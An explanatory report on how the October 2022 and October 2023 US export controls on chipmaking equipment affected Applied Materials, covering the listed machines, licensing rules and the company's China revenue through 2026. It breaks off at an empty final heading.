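# Applied Materials and the October 2023 update to US semiconductor export controls

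## Applied Materials and the controls of October 2022

Applied Materials, a US company based in Santa Clara, California, makes machines that other companies use to make computer chips. Many of its customers are in China. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, has restricted what such companies may sell there. Its stated aim is to keep China's military from getting advanced chips and the artificial intelligence and supercomputing that run on them. BIS revised the controls on 17 October 2023. A month later, Applied told investors that the revision would have no further material effect on its business, and reported in the same statement that 44% of its revenue for the quarter had come from China. The explanation for how both could be true lies largely in which of the company's machines and customers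 the original 2022 rule covered.

### What the machines do

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For a typical layer, a deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or silicon. A lithography scanner then projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on top, and an etcher removes the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity where transistors will form. Other machines heat the wafer briefly to change the properties of the films, or polish it flat so that the next layer is positioned correctly. Inspection machines use light or electron beams to measure features and look for defects, so that engineers can notice a drifting process before it ruins a large batch. An advanced chip takes many hundreds of such steps.

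Applied sells machines for nearly all of them. Applied Materials' *Form 10-K* (2022), its annual report to US securities regulators for the fiscal year that ended on 30 October 2022, lists equipment for several kinds of deposition, as well as etchers, implanters, polishers and a range of inspection tools. Physical vapour deposition lays down metal films. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react on the wafer's surface to form a solid film. Atomic layer deposition grows films thin and even enough to line structures a few nanometres across.

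Applied Materials does not sell lithography scanners. ASML of the Netherlands dominates that market, with Nikon and Canon of Japan far behind. A scanner only draws the pattern, so to make working chips a fab also needs deposition machines to lay down the film and etching machines to cut the pattern into it.

Applied has rivals for almost everything it sells. Among US companies, the investor site Hudson Labs lists Lam Research as Applied's direct competitor in deposition and etch, and KLA as a major one in inspection and measurement. The main Japanese competitor is Tokyo Electron, which also makes deposition and etch machines. Kokusai Electric competes in deposition and Hitachi High-Tech in measurement. The Dutch company ASM International is strong in atomic layer deposition, and ASML overlaps with Applied in electron-beam inspection.

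Services brought in $1.42 billion of Applied's $6.75 billion in sales in the last quarter of fiscal 2022. That year, its service engineers supported more than 49,000 installed systems, including those for making display screens, with spare parts, upgrades and repairs. A control on parts and engineers can therefore hurt a fab that already owns all the machines it needs.

### How the rule worked

BIS released the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022. It restricted the sale to China of advanced computing chips, the kind used to train AI models. It also restricted the means of making advanced chips in China, which was the part that concerned Applied. According to the BIS press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the equipment restrictions took effect on 7 October, new limits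 on US persons on 12 October, and the chip restrictions on 21 October. Machines already on the dock or in transit on 7 October had one month to reach their destination.

BIS used two kinds of control on equipment. A list-based control requires a licence for a machine because of its technical features, whoever the buyer is. For this, BIS created a new Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code that identifies an item on the US control list. The eleven entries in ECCN 3B090 were narrow and all described deposition machines, with none for etchers, implanters or inspection tools. One covered equipment that electroplates cobalt. Another covered machines that fill tiny holes with tungsten or cobalt from the bottom up and leave no gap wider than 3 nanometres. A third covered atomic layer deposition of the metal that sets the voltage at which a transistor switches on.

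The controls on deposition equipment were awkward for Applied because metal deposition was its largest business unit, according to its chief executive, Gary Dickerson. He also described its products for advanced chips as particularly distinctive in Applied Materials' *AMAT Q4 2022 Earnings Call* (2022). Machines in 3B090 and parts specially designed for them now needed a licence for any destination in China. BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the applicant showed strong reason to approve. It would review applications case by case for fabs in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries.

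An end-use control attaches the licence requirement to a sale because of what the buyer will do with the item, and here BIS cast much wider. The new section 744.23 of its regulations required a licence for any item subject to US export rules, down to an ordinary spare part, if the exporter knew that it would go into developing or producing chips at a fab in China that made any of these:

- logic chips with a non-planar transistor architecture, or with a production technology node of 16/14 nanometres or less;
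- NAND memory chips with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM memory chips with a production technology node of 18 nanometres half-pitch or less.

A technology node is a generation of manufacturing process. Its number once gave the size of a real feature on the chip, but for logic chips, which do the computing, it is now mostly a label. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. DRAM is a computer's working memory, and its half-pitch is still a physical measurement, equal to half the distance from one line to the next in the repeating grid of memory cells. NAND, the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives, gets denser by stacking cells upwards, which is why BIS counted layers. Current runs along a flat surface in older, planar transistors. Non-planar transistors carry it through a raised fin, or through thin sheets inside the gate, so that the gate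 controls it from several sides.

Under the text of the rule, a logic chip met the threshold if it was non-planar or was made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. In its press release, BIS described the threshold as non-planar chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, as if a chip had to meet both conditions. A fab making fin transistors at 22 nanometres would therefore meet the threshold in the rule but not the one described in the press release.

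The test also depended on what the fab made, not on what the machine did there. An etcher built for 20-year-old processes needed a licence if it was going to a facility that made 14-nanometre chips, but not if it was going to one that made only mature-node chips, those below the thresholds. The requirement depended on what the exporter knew. A seller who did not know whether a Chinese fab made advanced chips needed a licence for any chipmaking machine on the control list, including the ordinary etchers and deposition machines that could otherwise go to China freely. BIS told exporters that a signed end-use statement was good practice, but that they should also weigh all other available information. Another clause covered parts bound for Chinese companies that were developing or building their own chipmaking machines.

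US export rules normally apply to goods, so they may not cover a machine made abroad with little American content. BIS therefore also required US persons, which include citizens, permanent residents and US companies, to get a licence before shipping such a machine to a Chinese fab above the thresholds, helping someone else to ship it, or servicing it there. For machines that matched the description in 3B090, the requirement applied whatever the fab made. An American engineer could no longer repair a Japanese etcher on a 14-nanometre line in Shanghai without a licence. Applied has plants in Singapore, Israel and Taiwan, but as a Delaware corporation it is a US person, so it could not easily avoid the controls by producing abroad.

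BIS expected few licence applications under the chipmaking controls. It estimated 50 extra applications a year for 3B090, 25 for the end-use control on chipmaking and 5 for US persons, compared with 1,600 for the new controls on advanced computing chips. A presumption of denial gives companies little reason to apply, which may partly explain why the chipmaking estimates were so low for a market worth billions of dollars.

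### What Applied lost and what it went on selling

Within a week of the rule, Applied revised its outlook (Printed Electronics Now, 2022). It estimated that the rule would cut sales in the quarter ending on 30 October by about $400 million, plus or minus $150 million, and expected a similar effect in the next quarter. It also expected charges of about $0.23 a share, mainly for inventory and for reworking machines.

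Brice Hill, the chief financial officer of Applied Materials, reported on the company's November call that the actual cut for that quarter was about $280 million. He expected a cut of about $490 million in the following quarter. The company put the loss for all of fiscal 2023 at up to $2.5 billion, just under a tenth of its fiscal 2022 sales of $25.8 billion, but hoped to reduce it to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion.

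Applied calculated the $2.5 billion by adding up its orders from the affected Chinese customers. It left out the fabs of multinational companies in China and did not allow for selling blocked machines to other customers. Such sales would reduce the real loss, because at the time Applied could not build machines fast enough to meet demand. Its order backlog had grown by 62% in a year to $19 billion, and the quarter in which the rule cost it $280 million was still a record. However, a count of existing orders leaves out those that the same customers would have placed later. The figure is therefore a reasonable guide to one year's blocked business in China but a poor one to the effect on the company as a whole.

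Hill described three ways the loss might shrink. Some customers could show that their technology lay within the limits, Applied could get licences for them, or they might change their plans to stay below the thresholds. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, asked whether such changes would simply add unneeded capacity for older chips. Hill did not think so and expected all the equipment to be used. If a Chinese company gave up on 14-nanometre chips and built a 28-nanometre fab with flat transistors, Applied could again lawfully sell it any machine not covered by 3B090.

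The controls stopped the supply of machines, parts and support to Chinese-owned fabs above the thresholds, and sales of the listed deposition machines to any Chinese-owned fab. Applied suspended shipments and support where the rule required it. It could still sell most of its range to mature-node fabs in China and service those machines. Applied calls much of its mature-node business ICAPS, after the markets for such chips: the Internet of Things, communications, automotive, power and sensors. On a February 2023 call, preserved on the annotation site Docoh, the company said its service business was on track to grow that year even after the export controls. In May, TelecomLead's *Applied Materials targets revenue of $6.15 bn* (2023) repeated a Reuters report that Chinese buyers were rushing to stock up on tools for older kinds of chip.

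After the October rule, BIS also added Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading NAND maker, to its Entity List in December 2022. The list names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Applied said in its 10-K that it expected export rules issued that month to remove about another $989 million from its longer-term backlog.

### Two complaints

BIS asked for comments on the October 2022 rule and published a summary of them, with its answers, a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Much of the criticism was of two kinds.

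One complaint was that the United States had acted alone. Many commenters argued that foreign machines outside US jurisdiction would undercut the controls, and that foreign companies would "design out" American products to avoid the rules, so US toolmakers would lose business while China lost little. Applied warned investors in its 10-K that the new rules had already increased its exposure to foreign competition, and that foreign businesses could displace it if it failed to get licences. Companies with sales at stake have an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is hard to fault where a close substitute exists. If Tokyo Electron can supply an equivalent etcher, a Chinese chipmaker that can't buy from Applied can buy that one instead. BIS replied that it was seeking agreement among the allies, but that the threat was too urgent to wait for it.

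Other commenters thought the controls could be evaded. One wrote that some Chinese chipmakers resell equipment, or even whole production lines, to companies that make military products, and doubted that Washington could control a machine once it was in China. BIS agreed that transfers within China were a concern, but answered that they already needed authorisation and that equipment makers usually have staff on site. The second safeguard depends heavily on the sellers and is weakest where a buyer can do without their engineers. A commenter also pointed out that 3B090 covered machines that deposit cobalt with an electric current but not those that do it by chemical reaction alone. BIS accepted this and corrected the omission in 2023. It had already extended the October 2022 controls to Macau in January 2023, because it feared that goods would pass through there to the mainland.

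Japan issued controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. The Netherlands published its own at the end of June, effective 1 September. This met part of the industry's complaint, since both countries now required licences for some of the machines that compete with American ones. But these controls covered only listed equipment. One commenter had objected to BIS that no ally had placed a comparable end-use control on its own nationals, and the new rules did not change that. A Japanese company could still sell an unlisted etcher to an advanced Chinese fab to which Applied could not send a spare part.

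## What the October 2023 rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released three documents on 17 October 2023. One revised the controls on advanced computing chips, another revised those on chipmaking equipment, and the third added 13 organisations to the Entity List. According to the BIS press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the 13 were two Chinese entities and their subsidiaries, all involved in developing advanced computing chips. BIS told contract chipmakers that they would need a licence to send chips to these organisations, which suggests that the 13 design chips but leave the manufacturing to others, and so do not buy deposition machines.

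The chip rule changed the test for which processors need a licence. BIS stopped counting how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and, to prevent workarounds, added a limit on performance density, or computing performance relative to the chip's area. Exporters of chips just below the limits had to notify the government before shipping to arms-embargoed countries, and officials had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Exporters also needed a licence to send restricted chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. These changes mattered a great deal to chip designers but very little to Applied, whose concern was the equipment rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023.

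### A longer list of machines

In the equipment rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) abolished ECCN 3B090, the code it had created a year earlier for certain deposition machines. It moved its contents into 3B001, an older, general code for chipmaking equipment. The bureau thought exporters and enforcement officers would find similar machines more easily under one code. It also expected other countries to adopt the same controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the forum in which 42 states agree on lists of goods with both civilian and military uses.

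BIS kept ten of the eleven old entries in some form and added nine new deposition entries. It also added machines for etching, crystal growth, annealing and cleaning, and several tools for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns. BIS had determined that, with limited exceptions, fabs use the new items only to make logic chips above its thresholds.

The etching entries show how specific the list is. BIS had dropped an earlier control on plasma etchers in 2015 because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement also made them. In 2023 it restored controls on a much narrower group of etchers. The newest non-planar transistors, called gate-all-around, use a stack of thin silicon sheets. To make the stack, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches away the silicon-germanium from the side until only the silicon sheets remain. The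 etcher has to remove the silicon-germanium while leaving the silicon in place, so two entries cover machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon, one for etching with gas and one for etching with liquid.

Two further entries cover etchers that cut straight down. One covers machines for etching holes in insulating material that are less than 100 nanometres wide at the top and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. The machine must also have pulsed radio-frequency power and gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds. The other entry sets no hole dimensions but requires the same power and valve features, plus a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. Each entry covers only etchers that have all the features it lists.

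Epitaxy grows a layer of silicon or silicon-germanium that continues the crystal underneath. The new entry, 3B001.a.4, covers epitaxy machines with several chambers under high vacuum or inert gas, a chamber for cleaning the wafer before growth, and an operating temperature of 685°C or below. Water or oxygen on the surface would spoil the crystal, and too much heat lets germanium drift into the neighbouring silicon.

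The 16 deposition entries, 3B001.d.1 to d.16, mostly concern wiring. BIS explained that the contacts and lowest wires on a chip are its smallest, and that they now limit how well the transistors perform. A wire usually needs a lining to stop its metal from spreading into the surrounding insulator. As the wire shrinks, the lining takes up a larger share of the space and leaves less for the conductor. Entry d.12 covers machines that grow tungsten or molybdenum without this lining, and d.13 covers the deposition of ruthenium. Several parts of d.4 cover systems that carry out a sequence of steps without exposing the wafer to air. Entries d.14 to d.16 cover insulating films that reduce the capacitance between neighbouring structures, which lowers the chip's power consumption. Entry d.5 covers carbon hard masks, the tough films that protect parts of the wafer during etching.

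The annealing entry, 3B001.o, covers machines that heat copper, cobalt or tungsten in a vacuum until the metal flows and closes any gaps. BIS justified the entry by saying that annealing repairs defects in silicon wafers, which is true but has little to do with these machines. It gave a more relevant reason for the cleaning entry, 3B001.p, which is that a particle a few nanometres across can cause a short circuit on an advanced chip.

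BIS added no new controls on much of Applied's product range. It added no new class of ion implanter, and the only inspection tools it added were for EUV masks, the plates that carry the pattern. It also noted that the cleaning controls were not meant for polishing machines that also wash and dry the wafer. The new entries did cover deposition and etching, Applied's main business, but only particular versions of those machines.

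### How far the rule followed the allies

Applied would describe the update largely as an alignment with allied controls. The timing fits that description, since BIS acted three months after Japan's list took effect and less than seven weeks after the Dutch one. The move to 3B001, a code that already held Wassenaar controls, fits too. BIS also wrote that only Wassenaar members made the precise etchers it was listing, so an agreement among them could in principle cut off the supply.

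The treatment of lithography scanners points to the limits of that agreement. US rules normally leave a foreign-made machine alone if controlled American content makes up only a small share of its value, usually up to 25% for goods going to China. BIS set this "de minimis" share at zero for one class of scanner, so that a single controlled American part could bring the machine under US jurisdiction. The scanner had to resolve features of 45 nanometres or less, under this formula:

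resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can take in. An immersion scanner, which has water between the lens and the wafer, uses 193-nanometre light and has an aperture of about 1.35, so its resolution by this formula is 36 nanometres. A dry scanner with the same light and an aperture of 0.93 has a resolution of 52 nanometres and falls outside the control. The zero share applied where the scanner's overlay, the error in aligning a new pattern with the one already on the wafer, was more than 1.50 nanometres but no more than 2.4.

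BIS waived the zero-percent threshold for US content if the country that first exported the machine had it on its own control list, and recorded in a footnote that Japan had listed immersion scanners. The Dutch list covered only those with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. In practice, the United States was therefore claiming control over ASML's less precise immersion scanners, which the Dutch government had chosen not to list, but only when they were bound for advanced logic production.

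Another difference was that Japan's controls applied to exports to all regions, whereas BIS required licences for its new entries only for Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, its list of countries under a US arms embargo. BIS also kept its end-use controls, despite the commenter's objection that no ally had imposed similar ones. It conceded that the newly listed machines were "not yet formally controlled under a multilateral regime". The rule was therefore aligned with allied controls mainly in part of its equipment list.

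### Countries, buildings and toolmakers

The licence requirement for listed equipment had covered China and Macau. The October 2023 rule extended it to the rest of Country Group D:5, adding 21 countries, including Russia, Belarus, Iraq and Venezuela. Few of these countries make chips in any quantity, but BIS wanted to see where machines and parts were going, in case they went through a third country.

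The chip controls covered more countries than the equipment controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the chip controls extended to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, while the equipment controls extended only to D:5 and Macau. A data centre in the United Arab Emirates, which is in D:4, therefore needed a licence for an advanced processor, but a fab there would not have needed one for a newly listed deposition machine.

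BIS was less consistent about the control on supplying advanced fabs. In its introduction to the equipment rule, BIS wrote that it had widened the country scope throughout that section of the regulations, but the binding text still limited the control to facilities in China or Macau.

BIS also clarified that "facility" meant a building. A company might make 14-nanometre chips in one building and 40-nanometre chips in the next, and the end-use control would apply only to the first. A supplier can therefore keep selling mature-node equipment to the second building if it can keep its sales to the two separate. The control did not cover a building used only for development, but it did cover a research fab that also produced advanced chips, even if it never made them in volume.

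Commenters complained that "technology node" had no consistent meaning. BIS tied the term to a 2016 industry roadmap and adopted the roadmap's method for calculating the half-pitch of DRAM. The method divides the memory cell's area by 4, 6 or 8, depending on the layout, and takes the square root. With a factor of 6, a cell of 1,944 square nanometres has a half-pitch of 18 nanometres and meets the threshold. Another commenter wanted BIS to drop NAND from the controls because the chips were widely available. BIS kept the limit at 128 layers, which it said already separated ordinary chips from worrying ones.

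A seller that did not know what a Chinese fab made still needed a licence for any chipmaking machine on the control list. BIS confirmed to one commenter that this amounted to a duty to find out. A distributor that could not trace all its products needed a licence for all of them, unless it could separate out those that would not go into making chips in China. Companies asked for a public list of advanced fabs, since two sellers could study the same customer and reach different conclusions. BIS replied that it would add more of these fabs to the Entity List as it identified them, but that the list would never be complete. It also said that Chinese companies that were open about their capabilities would be less affected by the control. This gives mature-node fabs good reason to show suppliers what they make, but it also gives advanced fabs a reason to lie about their production.

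A separate control targeted China's own toolmakers. BIS narrowed it from any item under US jurisdiction to items on the control list, so ordinary screws and tubing no longer needed a licence. The control applied only to building equipment for the stages up to a finished wafer, and it excluded spare parts for machines already in service. BIS refused to exempt tools for older chips because many machines work for both old and new processes. If a Chinese company learned to build a good general-purpose etcher, an advanced fab could buy it and ignore the American end-use control.

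### What BIS loosened

In several entries BIS replaced "capable of" with "designed for" or similar words, because it had realised that the old wording could cover machines meant for older logic chips if they were also capable of more advanced work. One commenter pointed out that fabs had used chemical vapour deposition of tungsten at 90 nanometres and above for more than two decades. BIS limited the entry on tungsten deposition to machines that fill a hole with tungsten selectively from the bottom up.

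The October 2023 rule dropped entry 3B090.a.6, which had covered physical vapour deposition machines able to deposit a cobalt layer up to 10 nanometres thick on top of copper or cobalt wiring. A commenter objected that chipmakers had used such equipment for more than a decade, for instance at the 65-nanometre node, and BIS agreed. The change helped Applied Materials, whose largest business was metal deposition. However, BIS kept its control on systems that build the wiring itself by depositing a cobalt or ruthenium layer and then copper.

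The new exclusion for US persons helped Applied's competitors more than it helped Applied. American citizens and permanent residents no longer needed a licence under these provisions if they worked for a company based in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, which include Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The company also could not have a majority owner from an arms-embargoed country. An American engineer at a Japanese toolmaker could once again repair a Japanese etcher on a 14-nanometre line in Shanghai. The exclusion covered only individuals, so Applied remained bound as a company. BIS said it wanted to stop discouraging companies from employing Americans in work that allied governments controlled or might later control.

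The control on toolmaking had also hurt US and allied companies with suppliers in China. One commenter's business depended on sending parts, software and technology to China for building crystal pullers, the machines that grow silicon ingots. All its exports were on hold, leaving its supply-chain team with no work. BIS had handled such cases through individual letters, but now issued a temporary general licence that let companies based in the United States or the allied groups keep sending less sensitive items to their Chinese suppliers. BIS expected only 11 companies to need to keep records under the licence.

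That licence was due to end on 31 December 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended it in December 2024, and *Revision BIS License Type C65* (2024), a notice to users of the US export-filing system, gave 31 December 2026 as the new end date for many equipment items. Yet the paragraph that held the licence is empty in BIS's *Part 736*, the regulation as it stood on 28 November 2026. The October 2023 rule had included an instruction to delete the paragraph on 1 January 2026. That instruction may have taken effect despite the extension, though BIS may instead have ended the licence on purpose.

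BIS expected the overall paperwork burden on companies to fall, because the exclusions and narrower paragraphs would outweigh the extension to more countries. It made this estimate under a law on paperwork, so the estimate covers hours spent on forms and can't be used to predict lost sales. BIS did not mention the longer list of machines when making it.

### One sale, four buyers

The table compares two Applied deposition machines under the November 2023 rules. One deposits tungsten without a barrier, so it falls under 3B001.d.12. The other is an ordinary machine classified under 3B991, which does not by itself require a licence for China. None of the buyers is on the Entity List.

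| Buyer in China | Listed machine | Ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned mature-node fab | Licence; case-by-case review | No licence |
| Chinese-owned advanced-node fab | Licence; presumption of denial | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Chinese-owned fab, node unknown to the seller | Licence; presumption of denial | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Korean-owned advanced-node fab | Licence; presumption of approval | Licence; presumption of approval |

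The restriction in the first row is looser than it was. Under the October 2022 rule, a license application to sell a listed machine to any Chinese-owned fab faced a presumption of denial, however old the fab's processes. The October 2023 rule gave Applied at least a chance of selling one to a mature-node fab.

BIS also made an exception that could change the outcome in the two middle rows. It would presume approval if a foreign-made machine outside US jurisdiction was available and did the same job. This addressed the complaint that American companies were losing sales to foreign ones for no gain in security. Interpreted generously, the exception could have let Applied sell many ordinary etchers and deposition machines to advanced Chinese fabs, since Tokyo Electron and others make similar ones. But it only guided how BIS reviewed applications, and BIS kept the right to consider the customer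 and the level of technology.

The Korean row is also more complicated in practice. From 2023, some foreign-owned fabs had validated end user status, which let them receive American equipment without individual licences, according to the trade site GovCon Exec. That arrangement ended on 31 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security's order closing Validated End-User programme*. Samsung and SK hynix then received annual licences for 2026, according to Reuters reports relayed in IBS Electronics' *U.S. Replaces Open-Ended China Fab Access with Annual Licenses*.

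### Corrections in April 2024

BIS released corrections to the chip and equipment rules on 29 March 2024, effective 4 April. They changed the limits on US persons and corrected some of the tool entries in 3B001 and 3B991, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Rule to Update, Correct Chip Controls* (2024). The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* describes both substantive changes and clarifications. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main US trade group, filed its *SIA Comments on Corrections and Clarifications IFR* (2024) on 29 April, the last day for comments. BIS was still reviewing comments on the corrections and on both October 2023 rules when it issued its next large set of equipment controls in December 2024.

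## What Applied Materials said the update did to its business

Applied gave investors its view of the October 2023 rules on 16 November, the day before the equipment rule took effect, when it reported results for the quarter and fiscal year that had ended on 29 October. In the prepared remarks for Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), Gary Dickerson described the changes as "primarily focused on alignment with other countries". He called the rules complex and said the company was working with the government to clarify certain details, but saw "no incremental material impact to Applied at this time". Brice Hill repeated the assessment and said China accounted for 44% of revenue for the quarter and 27% for the year.

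Dickerson's claim allowed for some loss from the rule. "Incremental" meant on top of the October 2022 rule, which Applied had estimated would cost it up to $2.5 billion in fiscal 2023. "Material" is a term from US securities law for what a reasonable investor would consider important. Applied had $26.5 billion in annual revenue, so a loss of tens of millions could easily be immaterial.

Neither executive explained why the effect would be so small, but the update overlapped heavily with the October 2022 rule. Fabs used the newly listed machines almost only for advanced logic chips, and the 2022 rule had already stopped Applied from selling to Chinese-owned makers of those chips. Applied could lose sales from the longer list only at mature-node fabs that wanted an advanced machine, and the update had loosened the licensing policy for those fabs.

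The company's written warnings that day were more guarded. In its results release, Applied Materials (2023) listed the "implementation and interpretation of new export regulations and license requirements" among the risks to its forecasts, and also mentioned its ability to get licences "on a timely basis, if at all". Companies publish such lists to protect against lawsuits, and this one also included inflation and epidemics, so it is not evidence that Applied privately expected a loss. But the word "interpretation" fits Dickerson's remark about details that still needed clarifying.

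### How China reached 44%

Applied's sales in China were $2.96 billion in the October 2023 quarter, or 44% of its $6.72 billion total. A year earlier they were $1.34 billion, or 20% of $6.75 billion. Total revenue barely changed, so sales elsewhere fell by about as much as sales in China rose, roughly $1.6 billion. Most of the decline was in Taiwan, where sales fell from $2.07 billion to $0.92 billion. Sales in South Korea and Southeast Asia also fell.

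China's share of Applied's sales rose both because sales there grew and because sales elsewhere fell. If sales outside China had stayed at the previous year's level, China's $2.96 billion would have been about 35% of the total instead of 44%. Sales elsewhere fell because makers of advanced logic chips and NAND memory were buying less equipment in 2023.

Hill attributed the growth in China "largely" to equipment for trailing-edge DRAM (memory made with older processes), sales of which came to nearly $500 million. But DRAM accounts for only about 40% of the growth, since China sales rose by roughly $1.2 billion in three months, from about $1.7 billion in the July quarter. Without the $500 million, China would still have supplied about 40% of revenue ($2.46 billion of $6.22 billion).

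Most of the rest was mature-node (ICAPS) business. Hill expected Chinese demand to stay healthy because the country's factories made far fewer chips than its share of world demand would suggest. He also argued that its new fabs would produce less than their nominal capacity until their defect rates fell. Over the full year, new chipmaking machines sold in China made up 20% of company sales, and services and display equipment there made up another 7%.

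These sales were also unusually profitable. In the question session transcribed in *AMAT Q4 2023 Earnings Call*, Hill said the high share of sales from China had raised the company's gross margin by about one percentage point. His other figures imply a rise of 0.6 or 0.7 points, since he put the underlying margin at 46.6% or 46.7% and the reported margin was 47.3%.

Dickerson preferred to cite the annual figure for China sales, which fell slightly from $7.254 billion in fiscal 2022 to $7.247 billion in fiscal 2023. Other Chinese orders therefore made up for almost everything Applied could no longer ship in the first full year under the October 2022 controls. But China's share of revenue rose steeply during fiscal 2023, from about 19% in the first half to 27% in the third quarter and 44% in the fourth.

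The 44% reflects sales made under the 2022 rule, so it can't show how the October 2023 rule affected Applied's sales. BIS released the new rule 12 days before the quarter ended, and it took effect 19 days after the quarter ended. At most, some customers may have hurried to take delivery after reading it.

### The DRAM shipments

Deutsche Bank analyst Sidney Ho asked why Applied's DRAM business was growing in a weak market. Hill answered that part of the growth came from Chinese customers whose process "was recently clarified to be within the rules". The timing rules out the October 2023 update as the source of that clarification, even though Hill spoke a month after BIS issued it.

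Applied had told investors about these sales in August, two months before the rule. According to a rough machine transcript, *Q3 2023 Applied Materials Inc Earnings Call*, the company forecast that DRAM revenue would rise by about $500 million in the next quarter, mainly from trailing-edge shipments. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein asked whether the increase came from a Chinese customer. Hill said the growth was "related to confirming technologies that we can ship to customers in China", and that a small amount had shipped in the quarter just ended, so the confirmation must have come by the end of July 2023.

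Hill did not say who had confirmed it, or how. BIS may have answered a question from Applied or the customer, or Applied may have studied the customer's process itself. The rule needed clarifying because BIS did not publish its method for calculating the half-pitch of DRAM until October 2023, and a process close to the threshold could have fallen on either side. The method evidently did not put the customer back over the threshold, since Hill said on the November call that DRAM shipments to China would stay high in the following quarter.

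He did not name the buyer either. It was probably ChangXin Memory Technologies, because it is by far the largest Chinese-owned DRAM maker. The orders made up more than a third of all the DRAM equipment that Applied sold in the October quarter.

In August, Timothy Arcuri of UBS wondered whether a Chinese customer was buying machines early for fear of further controls. China had recently restricted purchases from Micron, the American memory maker, and now a Chinese rival was buying an extra $500 million of Applied's machines. Since a fab also buys from other toolmakers, Arcuri estimated that this implied $2 billion to $2.5 billion of extra equipment spending in one quarter. Hill did not think the customer was buying early. He said the process already existed and he expected the customer to put the machines to work as quickly as possible.

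Hill added that the Chinese orders did not increase total equipment sales worldwide. He argued that if Applied could not ship the machines to China, it would ship them to a fab somewhere else, because overall demand for memory determines how many machines the industry needs. That would be true if Chinese fabs built only what the market required, but it is less convincing when a government pays for factories to reduce reliance on imports. On the November call, Hill himself gave self-sufficiency and state incentives as reasons for China's spending. His argument is also hard to reconcile with the industry's complaint about export controls, since the controls would cost American toolmakers very little if they could sell every blocked machine to another buyer.

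### China's share after the rule took effect

Hill said on the November call that China's share would be high again in the January 2024 quarter and then return to about 30% as the DRAM shipments slowed. The table gives the figures for selected quarters. From January 2024, the figures in the last column are the reported share multiplied by total revenue, so each could be off by about $50 million before rounding.

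| Quarter ended | Total revenue | China's share | Sales in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $6.75 billion | 20% | $1.3 billion |
| July 2023 | $6.43 billion | 27% | $1.7 billion |
| October 2023 | $6.72 billion | 44% | $3.0 billion |
| January 2024 | $6.71 billion | 45% | $3.0 billion |
| April 2024 | $6.65 billion | 43% | $2.9 billion |
| July 2024 | $6.78 billion | 32% | $2.2 billion |
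| October 2024 | $7.05 billion | 30% | $2.1 billion |
| January 2025 | $7.17 billion | 31% | $2.2 billion |
| April 2025 | $7.10 billion | 25% | $1.8 billion |
| July 2025 | $7.30 billion | 35% | $2.6 billion |
| October 2025 | $6.80 billion | 29% | $2.0 billion |
| July 2026 | $9.12 billion | 28% | $2.6 billion |

The rule was in force for most of the January 2024 quarter, when China's share reached what Asianet Newsable later reported as its peak, and for all of the April quarter. Sales in China stayed close to $3 billion in both. This partly supports Applied's statement that the rule would have no further material effect, but totals this large could hide a $50 million loss on a few types of machine, and nobody can observe what Applied would have sold without the rule.

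Hill correctly forecast the level China's share would fall to, but the drop came one quarter later than he expected. The share was still 43% in April 2024 and fell to 32% in July. His explanation was incomplete, because removing $500 million of DRAM equipment from the January 2024 figures would have left China's share at about 40%. A slowdown in DRAM alone could not have brought it to 30%.

Between January and July 2024, sales in China fell by about $850 million while sales everywhere else rose by about $920 million. Either change alone would have lowered China's share of sales only to between 37% and 40%. On the November call, Chris Caso of Wolfe Research had asked whether the share would return to normal because other business grew rather than because China shrank. Hill had mentioned only the DRAM shipments in his answer, but the growth elsewhere mattered about as much.

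China's share of Applied's annual revenue rose from 27% in fiscal 2023 to 37% in fiscal 2024, then fell to 30% in fiscal 2025. Applied's sales in China were $7.25 billion in both fiscal 2022 and 2023, roughly $10 billion in fiscal 2024, and about $8.5 billion in fiscal 2025. Although the share had fallen most of the way back by fiscal 2025, sales were still about a sixth higher than in fiscal 2023.

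The 2026 figures show even more clearly that China's share of Applied's revenue could fall without a drop in dollar sales there. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Materials Q3 2026* (2026), China's share fell from 35% in the July 2025 quarter to 28% a year later. Total revenue rose from $7.30 billion to $9.12 billion, so sales in China were about $2.55 billion in both quarters. The share fell because sales in the rest of the world grew by nearly two-fifths.

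That growth has continued. EconoTimes' *Applied Materials Revenue Rises 53% to Record $10.41 Billion* (2026) covers the latest quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026, and puts full fiscal-year revenue at $34.45 billion, up 21%. Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026), a Dow Jones report, attributes the growth to demand from artificial intelligence. If sales in China had held at $2.55 billion in that quarter, their share of revenue would have dropped to about 25% simply because sales elsewhere grew.

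### What Applied expected from later rules

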